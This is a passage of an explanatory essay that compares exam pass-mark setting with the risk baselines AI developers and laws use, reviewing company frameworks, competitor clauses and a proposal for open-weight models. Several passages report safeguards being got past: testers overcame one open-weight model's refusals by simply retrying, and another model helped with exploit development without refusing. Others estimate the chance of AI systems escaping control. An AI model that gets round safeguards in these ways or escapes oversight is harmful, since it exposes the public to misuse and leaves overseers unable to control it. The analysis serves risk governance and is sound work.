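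The missing reasons matter even more when circumstances change. If equating shows that the next group is weaker, judges who based their figures on evidence should accept more failures. Judges who were worried about a staff shortage should accept more failures if the shortage ends, but not because the group is weaker. A board that has kept only the average can't tell which judges' figures are out of date. It could ask each judge for two figures, the share of candidates they believe to be competent and the highest failure rate they think the service can manage with.

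Even the choice of method can hide the reason for wanting a different pass rate. The committee for the American landscape architecture licensing examination switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's to produce the higher pass rates that the state boards expected. The boards may have had good evidence that more candidates were competent, or they may have just wanted more landscape architects. Either way, the cut score from Nedelsky's method looks like a judgment about the questions.

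### Glass's attack on absolute cuts

In 1978 Glass started a controversy by concluding that every method of setting absolute cuts was, as quoted by Cizek, "either blatantly arbitrary" or derived from "a set of arbitrary premises". If so, keeping pass rates from influencing those cuts might seem pointless.

Glass's main target was the idea of minimal competence. He asked for the lowest typing speed at which someone can work as a secretary, or the lowest reading level at which someone can succeed as a parent, and argued that any answer above zero has exceptions. Toxicologists had a similar problem with the "minimal lethal dose", which implied a dose that would kill most animals of a species while slightly smaller doses killed none. In 1927 the pharmacologist J. W. Trevan pointed out that no such dose exists.

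Glass also argued that methods which seem more scientific only postpone the arbitrary step. In 1972 James Block tried to find the best cut by experiment. He assigned 91 eighth-graders learning matrix algebra to five groups. Four groups studied until they could answer 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% of the questions on a test, and the fifth was a control. Block then measured the pupils' achievement on a separate test and their attitude to algebra. If achievement keeps rising with mastery, the best cut is 100%, which is useless as a standard. If long study also makes pupils dislike the subject, a lower cut may be best overall, but the choice of cut then depends on how much weight someone decides to give achievement relative to attitude.

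Block and Popham replied that a judgment need not be capricious. Other defenders added that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this only where people would make pass-fail decisions even without the test, and where the benefits of a standard outweigh the harm of wrong classifications. A licensing board, for example, has to decide who may practise, but someone evaluating a school can report the average and spread of scores and may not need a cut score.

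Popham and Block are right about capriciousness, but careful judges using different methods can still set very different pass marks. Shepard reports that one method failed 23% of candidates in a general surgery examination and another failed 46%. Glass took such differences as a reason to decide directly what proportion should fail, but the choice of proportion would also be arbitrary.

Shepard's more moderate position is that there is usually a wide range of credible absolute cuts, and that a board can sensibly consider pass rates within it. This is reasonable if the board first narrows the range using evidence about candidates' competence, and then considers consequences to help choose a cut within what remains. If the board sets the cut below that range because of the consequences, as may have happened in Georgia, it should admit that it is licensing people who don't meet the standard.

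### Norms behind the criteria

Another challenge to absolute standards is that they are really relative. No More Marking attributes to William Angoff the view that norms underlie most criteria. The likely source is Angoff (1974), *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT*, a memorandum on the American college entrance test. Its abstract makes the milder claim that SAT scores can reasonably be interpreted as both norm-referenced and criterion-referenced, and that the two interpretations don't conflict.

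Shepard argues that what we expect of a lawyer or a high-school graduate depends on what other people have managed to learn. Nobody would have called Einstein a genius if everyone could work out the theory of relativity. The minimum knowledge expected of a physician likewise depends partly on what other physicians have been able to master.

This is a good account of where many standards come from, but once a board freezes a norm, it works as an absolute standard for later candidates. Similarly, once people fixed the length of the foot, it no longer varied from person to person. Angoff also stresses in the abstract that a measure must be stable to be useful, whether it is the inch or the SAT scale.

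Criteria also differ in how much they depend on norms. The weight of a drowning swimmer doesn't depend on how well most lifeguards swim. If hardly any candidates can bring the swimmer back, that is a reason to train them better or hire more lifeguards.

### Mastery learning and patient safety

Medical educators have developed this argument furthest. Under mastery learning, trainees who don't reach the required standard get more training and retake the test until they do. Most mastery learning courses in health care have set their pass marks with Angoff's or Hofstee's method. Yudkowsky and colleagues object to this in *Setting mastery learning standards* (2015).

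They object that a trainee who meets a mastery standard should succeed in the next stage of training or in practice, and that neither an acceptable failure rate nor a picture of a borderline trainee shows that this will happen. In the "Mastery Angoff" procedure, judges therefore consider a trainee who is well prepared for the next stage instead of one who is barely competent. Typical past performance can also be a poor guide. If most trainees in earlier years left out a step that prevents infection, a panel that relied on their scores might accept the omission as normal.

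Yudkowsky and colleagues reject the assumption that a result is good enough because it is usual, but they still consider some past results useful. The evidence they recommend includes past performance data that predict later success, information on how different standards would affect future performance, results from suitable reference groups, and considerations of patient safety.

Patient safety also affects how scores should be combined. Suppose a procedure has a 25-step checklist, and leaving out any of five steps could injure the patient. With a cut of 80%, a trainee who omits all five but does everything else correctly scores 20 out of 25 and passes. *Setting mastery learning standards* supports conjunctive standards for items that affect clinical outcomes and for key areas of knowledge and skill. A trainee must meet each requirement separately, so good work elsewhere can't make up for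 a dangerous omission. Neither Hofstee's method nor Beuk's can express such a rule, because both start from a single total score.

Retraining also weakens the usual argument from consequences, because a trainee who fails the first attempt is delayed rather than lost to the profession, so a high initial failure rate need not cause a shortage of doctors. Retraining does take up teachers' time, and the trainee can't move on until it is complete. *Making the case for mastery learning assessments* says that whether a cut score is justified depends on its good and bad effects on learners, educational systems and patients. Consequences therefore still count in mastery learning, though preventing harm to patients may justify a long delay.

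Repeated attempts also make a test easier to pass. Suppose a trainee performs each of the five critical steps correctly 90% of the time, and mistakes on different steps are unrelated. The chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With three attempts and no improvement, the chance of passing at least once is about 93%. If a course allows repeated attempts, examiners may need to see several successful performances before they conclude that the trainee is safe.

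The case against acceptable failure rates is strongest for skills like these, where judges can link a particular omission to a particular injury. It is weaker for a broad written examination, where few questions are so directly linked to patient harm. Even for these skills, pass rates can still be evidence about whether the standard is sound. If a mastery panel's pass mark would fail most of the experienced doctors who perform a procedure safely, the panel should check whether its checklist measures safety at all.

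## Which baselines AI companies and laws use

A licensing board can check its pass mark against the later records of the people it licensed. AI developers have no such records for the harms that worry them most, such as someone starting an epidemic with a model's help, so they usually ask how much a model would add to an existing danger. The answer depends on what they compare the model with, and companies and lawmakers have chosen different comparisons.

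### Marginal risk and five baselines

A model's absolute risk is the total risk with the model. Its marginal risk is that total minus the risk in some baseline situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating absolute risk. A trial can at least show whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

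Suppose a developer gives volunteers without specialist training a harmless task that stands in for weapons work. Of 100 volunteers who use the new model, 40 succeed. The table gives invented results for other groups of 100, who use something other than the new model.

| What the volunteers may use | Number who succeed | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5 | 35 |
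| The same tools and the best AI models of 2023 | 10 | 30 |
| The best open-weight model today | 30 | 10 |
| The developer's previous model | 32 | 8 |
| The best competing model | 38 | 2 |

If the developer must add safeguards for a gain of 20 or more, the new model needs them under the first two baselines but not the other three.

All these figures are for models with their safeguards switched off. If the public version of the competing model normally refuses such requests, and only 12 volunteers succeed with it, the gain from an unprotected new model is 28 instead of 2. A comparison with a competitor therefore has to cover the competitor's safeguards as well as its model's abilities.

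A baseline tied to 2021 or 2023 works like a fixed reference group in an examination, so the threshold is in effect absolute. The choice of year matters because a later baseline already includes more help from AI.

A threshold that uses competing models and open-weight models as its baseline is a relative standard, because that reference group keeps changing. The baseline set by open-weight models can rise but hardly ever fall, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A competitor, however, can withdraw its model or add safeguards, and a developer that had relaxed its own protections because of that model would then have to restore them.

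A developer's own previous model is also a moving baseline, but the developer knows it well. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. Comparing a new model with an earlier one can't show that either is safe, but it can save work. If the earlier model was below a threshold and the new one is no more capable, the new one is below it too.

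*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently say which type they used. They want developers to state the type, because under a post-AI baseline each model can look safe while the combined risk grows.

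The label "pre-AI" is slightly misleading for 2023, when capable chatbots were already in wide use. In the invented table, five of the ten successes at the 2023 baseline come from AI. But the distinction is still useful, because the right question is whether the baseline rises when somebody releases a more dangerous model.

Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is also a relative standard with a moving reference group, but it tightens safety as the industry improves. An AI developer that compares itself with a less careful competitor instead uses the industry's weakest precautions as its reference. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker precautions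 by pointing out that another airline had killed more people.

### Where the comparison enters

A threshold's definition can include a comparison, so that a model crosses the threshold only if it adds enough to what people could already do. Alternatively, a company can leave competitors out of the definition and mention them only in a separate clause that reduces the safeguards required once a model crosses the threshold.

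An examination board could likewise set a relative pass mark. It could also set an absolute one and still let a candidate who fails it practise under light supervision because a neighbouring state requires no supervision, but then there would at least be a record that the candidate failed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar division. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report's "enabling capability thresholds" identify abilities that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. Its "acceptable training or deployment thresholds" determine whether a model that has crossed an enabling threshold is safe enough to train further or release with safeguards in place.

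According to the report, the choice of baseline arises mainly for the acceptable-deployment thresholds. A static historical standard is consistent and clear, but could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A marginal-risk assessment can take those weaker safeguards into account, but may let risk rise gradually, which the report calls "risk creep". The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice open and suggests that companies might benefit from a common practice.

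By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These six were the members of the Forum. The references range from a clause with explicit conditions to a phrase that may or may not include other companies' models.

### OpenAI's frozen years and its marginal-risk clause

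OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Novices here are people with a basic relevant technical background. Counterfactual assistance is help they wouldn't otherwise have had, and the framework measures it against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

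The same year appears in the rule for deciding which dangers to track. One of five criteria is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the outcome without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021. A competitor's release therefore can't move a model below either threshold.

OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline year for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The fixed year matters because researchers already work with AI. If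 OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's researchers, the pace of progress could rise steadily without any single model seeming to make much difference.

The cybersecurity threshold does not specify which year's defences it refers to. High means, among other things, that a model can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations. The meaning of these criteria depends on the date, even though they sound absolute. A target that counts as reasonably hardened today may not in three years, when defenders have better tools.

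Competitors come in later, in a section headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the following conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
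- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the last condition with very few. The protection would then depend mainly on the first condition, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

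Confirming what another company has done is also difficult. Williams and colleagues note that developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. Published results for a competitor's model may come from different tests or exaggerate what it can do. Some safeguards can't be observed from outside, and companies may keep others confidential. A developer that relies on public information can therefore easily overestimate what a competitor's model can do and underestimate how well it is protected, and both errors favour relaxing the developer's own safeguards.

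OpenAI's framework also allows a comparison with other companies when its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor the group considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it judges from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and from public evidence of their safeguards. That part of the framework doesn't repeat the marginal-risk clause's requirement of a public acknowledgement. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore affect an ordinary decision about sufficiency without OpenAI treating it as an adjustment under that clause.

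OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework sorts capabilities into tiers and keeps the 2021 baseline, in almost the same words, for the second tier of chemical and biological risk. Its lowest tiers instead compare a model with what is currently available. A model is in the first tier for chemical and biological risk if, for example, it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". The first cyber tier includes assistance equivalent to "publicly available resources".

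Neither phrase makes clear whether a downloadable AI model counts as a publicly available resource. If it does, a model could remain in the lowest tier because equally dangerous models were already public. But the same model would also fit the second tier if it gave novices enough help compared with 2021. A developer can avoid the conflict by applying the higher tier whenever both descriptions fit.

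In the second document, OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop the first, the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there. The levels were still in use that November, when OpenAI rated a model for vetted security researchers Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases and a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release. The test it describes is whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

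### Anthropic's move to conditional commitments

Anthropic has made its commitments depend on other developers more than OpenAI has. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments and only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

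Williams and colleagues date a broader clause to October 2024, and Anthropic kept it in the May 2025 version. It applied if another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

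Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't promise to remain more protective than the other developer. But its clause required it to admit the total risk, which a company could avoid admitting if it reported only the small amount of risk it added.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed the company to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

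Anthropic's policy now has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, including maintaining or improving its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The other lists what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic won't commit to following the second list unilaterally, but it has separately committed to stay in line with that list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

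Press reports focused on what this meant for pauses. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the promise to delay dangerous models would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it didn't lead its competitors. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the condition is that a competitor has already released a comparable or superior model. The two descriptions largely agree, since a company with an equal or better competitor has no lead.

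A lead is purely relative, so two models with the same dangerous ability could be treated differently because one appeared a few months before its competitors and the other a few months after. One rationale for the condition is that a developer that is ahead can pause without immediately letting someone else take the lead. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that in version 3.1 the company added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though this does not require it to do so.

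GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In November 2026, under the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had met such a threshold. This fits the incentive argument but is weak evidence for it, because the models had improved in the meantime and the definition had changed.

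The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, thezvi interprets these reports as a way to be candid about absolute risk even where the marginal risk is small, but objects that the policy is now a plan that Anthropic can change and that it binds the company to very little.

Anthropic's threshold definitions, however, still use frozen baselines. One threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, "otherwise" is defined as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's comparable baseline is 2021, so the same model could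 appear to add less under Anthropic's definition, but the two thresholds are hard to compare directly because they concern different people and weapons.

Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research uses two baselines. One is the rate of progress that would occur without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at double both rates and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. It can also be met by models that could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost. In Anthropic's illustration of doubling, computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Double the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

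This baseline is harder to apply than a calendar year. Once AI does much of the research, nobody can observe how fast researchers would have progressed without it, so the company has to estimate the baseline as well as the result. Past rates are on record, which is a good reason to require a comparison with them too.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The clauses of the other four companies are shorter, and Williams and colleagues quote them from the versions in force in October 2025.

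Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar ...". The company removed that sentence in September 2025. It kept the argument that some safeguards are much less useful to society unless the whole industry applies them, and added no promise to apply them alone. It also said that it might change the recommended security level for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

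That last provision is partly sound, because a thief who can download an equally capable model has little reason to steal one. But this argument applies only to protecting model weights. It doesn't justify letting a popular chatbot answer dangerous questions, because many of its users may never try to run a downloaded model.

Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in its threshold. The test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios, and a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

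Taken literally, this test has an odd result when two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. If either model would be enough for an attack, attackers who lacked one could use the other, so neither model is unique and neither is critical. Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Meta's framework doesn't make clear how the company applies its test, so Meta may avoid the literal reading in practice.

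Under its framework, also from February 2025, Microsoft assesses whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Part of this assessment is "the marginal capability uplift" that the model provides beyond currently available tools and information, including current open-weight models. A new open-weight release could therefore lower the level Microsoft assigns to its own model, even though the model has not changed.

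Amazon's thresholds for weapons and for cyberattacks depend on whether a model gives material "uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The example suggests an older kind of tool, but the wording could include other AI models. No year is specified for the comparison, so even internet search is a baseline that changes over time, especially now that search engines include AI answers.

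The next table sets out what each company compares its models with and what the comparison affects.

| Company and version | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021; research in 2024 | Defines two of the thresholds |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Competitors without comparable safeguards | Can reduce the safeguards owed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best AI models of 2023; pace of research without AI's help | Defines two of the thresholds |
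| Anthropic, July 2026 | Conduct of other developers | Decides whether it is committed to the industry-wide measures |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Can reduce the security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Any other way to the same outcome | Defines the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Helps to set the capability level |
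| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Defines the thresholds |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed baseline when they ask what a model can do, and consider competitors when they ask what they must do about it. A reader of their reports can therefore see, in principle, that a model is dangerous even if the company decides that stronger safeguards would achieve little. Meta's and Microsoft's wording combines the two questions, so a finding that a model is below the threshold could mean either that it can do little harm or that other models can do as much harm.

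### What the laws compare

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a relative definition with an absolute number. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it identifies mainly by their "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the definition becomes harder to meet as those models improve.

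The Act then presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetical step, and the total measures how much computation the training took. The threshold is fixed, but the Act allows the European Commission to change it to keep up with the state of the art. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

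The number is much easier to check than the definition, since a developer can estimate its computing power before training begins. But it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. If efficiency improved threefold each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, after two years a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a ninth of the computing power, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and stay below the threshold. A fixed university pass mark of 60% has the same weakness when exam papers vary in difficulty.

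A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. According to Williams and colleagues, its sixth commitment, on security, appears to let a developer judge security risks relative to other companies' open models. They find it less clear whether a developer may do the same for safety measures, such as those against misuse, and they consider the Act itself ambiguous about comparisons with competitors. The Code's distinction resembles Google DeepMind's, and the same reasoning supports it.

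California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also uses a fixed amount of computing power, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models it covers. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI follows the law's definition by including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework addresses much larger harms, involving thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

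The Californian definition excludes the risk from information that a model provides if people can get substantially similar information publicly from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that includes chatbots. This baseline changes as new books and websites are published, but a developer can't use the exception by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot or a free open-weight model gives the same answer.

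California's rule is a useful intermediate position. A baseline fixed to one year becomes awkward as ordinary knowledge spreads, because a fact that was obscure in 2021 may be in textbooks by 2030. The rule allows for that without letting each new AI model weaken the standard for the next. It could still become hard to apply if people copy AI answers onto public websites, since the information would then have a source that is not formally a model.

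### How many models each kind of line captures

Whether a threshold is fixed or moving also affects how many models a regulator must deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number up to 2028 under several rules based on computing power.

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028 |
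| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | About 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 |

The first two ranges are 90% intervals, and the last gives median forecasts. The number of newly captured models also grows each year under the fixed rules, but hardly changes under the rule linked to the frontier.

The failure rates at Groningen and Maastricht showed the same contrast. A regulator with a small staff might like a steady 15 models a year, just as a school might like a steady number of pupils in its remedial class. But the number stays steady because the threshold moves, so the regulator can't tell from it whether the models that fall below the threshold have become safe.

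Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The moving line is then at 5 × 10²⁵, and a new model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ is above it. If someone later trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷, the line rises to 2 × 10²⁶. An identical model to the earlier one, trained after that, would be below the line, so the rule would not apply to it.

Whether a threshold should follow the frontier depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants early warning of unfamiliar dangers has good reason to follow the frontier, because new abilities will probably appear there first. One that wants to prevent help with a known weapon should focus on the level at which that help becomes effective, which doesn't rise when someone builds a bigger model. A fixed amount of computing power is also a poor proxy for that level, but a regulator can correct the number as evidence accumulates.

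### A proposal for open-weight releases

In November 2026 two Chinese organisations proposed a scheme that uses the distance from the frontier to decide how much testing an open-weight model needs. Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI develops open-weight models itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, would scale the duties by comparison with the best closed models, whose weights are not public:

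- A release that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing beforehand, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- A release level with the frontier needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- A release well below it needs only lighter measures, such as simplified testing and self-governance by the community and industry.

The argument is that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That is true, but closed frontier models are the wrong baseline. Closed models may refuse dangerous requests, and their developers can monitor users and close accounts. An open-weight model can be well below the frontier and still be the first to provide a dangerous ability without these safeguards. To estimate the added risk, a developer would have to compare the model with existing open-weight models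 and with what closed models provide when their safeguards are on.

Distance from the frontier makes more sense as a rough guide to how much testing a model needs. A model more capable than any existing one may have abilities that nobody has studied, whereas researchers have had time to examine what a model two years behind can do. But as the frontier advances, a model that would once have needed an audit moves into the group with the lightest testing requirements.

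The proposal has an absolute part that limits this problem. It adopts "red lines" from a companion framework for AI models in general, which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks. A model that crosses one should not be released until its developer has reassessed it, however many similar models exist. For models in an intermediate zone between the red lines and the broadly acceptable group, a developer can release the model in stages or give access only to vetted users. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, whose weights became public only after security partners had evaluated it in controlled settings and other users had gained access.

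They also argue that the thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed developer can test the system as it will run, with refusals and monitoring in place. An open-weight developer has to consider what a well-resourced group could get the model to do by retraining it, because safety training can often be removed cheaply. That group can then publish the altered version for people with no technical skill to use.

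The threshold also depends on how well a society can cope with the risks. For example, a model may be acceptable only where firms that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences. Better defences and a rival's release are different reasons to move the threshold, because better defences reduce the harm that a given ability can do, while a rival's dangerous model only reduces the share of the harm that the next developer has to attribute to itself. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change.

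## Does a relative AI threshold leave total risk unchanged?

A company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker can argue that the world becomes no more dangerous as a result. The argument has five premises:

1. Another available model is at least as good at the dangerous task and has weaker safeguards.
2. The company can verify this.
3. People who want to misuse a model know about the other one and can switch to it.
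4. They gain nothing by using the two models together.
5. Harm does not grow with the number of people who use weakly protected models, or with the number of systems that might escape human control.

If all five premises are true, anyone stopped by the company's safeguards can do the same harm with the other model, so stricter safeguards cost money and prevent very little. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitive but doubt most of the premises. They think it questionable that misusers know about the other model and can easily switch to it, and unlikely that combining models gives them nothing extra. These ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement.

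### Checking a competitor's model

Closed competitors are hard to check. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work, as Williams and colleagues note, so they have little to compare a competitor's with. Developers can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but only if the competitor cooperates.

An open-weight model is much easier to check, because anyone can download it and try to remove its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers overcame this by retrying a few times. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested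 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with both exploit development and offensive cyber operations without refusing.

The first two premises can therefore hold when the comparison is with an open-weight model, provided that it really is as capable.

### Misuse by people who may not switch

In the invented trial described earlier, 30% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the best open-weight model, and 5% succeed with only the tools of 2021. In a new example, 100 people attempt the same task. Of these, 40 know about the open-weight model and can run it, so 12 of them succeed. The other 60 know only a popular chatbot, which refuses to help, and three of them still succeed, bringing the total to 15.

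The chatbot's developer now drops its safeguards because an equally capable model is already public. The success rate among the 60 rises to 30%, and the total doubles to 30. If 95 of the 100 people had been able to switch, the total would have risen only from about 29 to 30. The argument depends heavily on how many people can switch, which Williams and colleagues do not estimate.

Switching models is probably getting easier. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed Claude Opus models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*). But Williams and colleagues point out that a misuser may still choose a famous model, or one they already use, over a more capable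 one.

Skilled groups can switch more easily than novices. So the argument is weaker for a threshold about helping novices, such as OpenAI's High level in biology, than for one about well-funded teams, such as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

The premise that two models are no better than one is doubtful for every kind of attacker. In an attack with two steps, one model might complete the first step 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, while another model has the opposite strengths. Either model alone completes both steps 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), but an attacker who uses the better model for each step succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The two models would look equally capable on an overall score, yet removing the safeguards from the second model would quadruple the attacker's chances.

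### Accidents and loss of control

The argument that a relative threshold leaves total risk unchanged fails completely for accidents, because the people harmed are not looking for a dangerous model and a competitor's poor record does not protect them. Williams and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that worsen users' mental health, assist suicide attempts or give bad medical advice. If a competitor with 10 million users harms 20 people per million, it harms 200 people. A company with 100 million users and better safeguards might harm two per million, which is also 200. If the company relaxes its safeguards to the competitor's level, it will harm 2,000.

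It also fails for loss of control, at least if the systems fail independently. If each system has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, and for ten systems it is 9.6%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour. If instead the systems share a flaw that makes them all fail or none, the total stays at 1%. Developers use similar methods, so the actual risk is probably between these cases.

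A marginal risk can be small because the total is already very high. If each system independently had a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe, five systems would bring the total risk to 96.9%, and a sixth would add only 1.6 percentage points. The sixth system's developer could accurately call its contribution small, even though catastrophe was almost certain.

### The costs of safeguards and the permanence of downloads

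The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse by people who can easily run an equally capable open-weight model. Nobody can recall that model, so the danger remains however strict a closed developer is. In the invented example, the chatbot's safeguards prevent 15 successes per 100 attempts when 40 of the 100 people can switch to the open-weight model, but only about one when 95 can.

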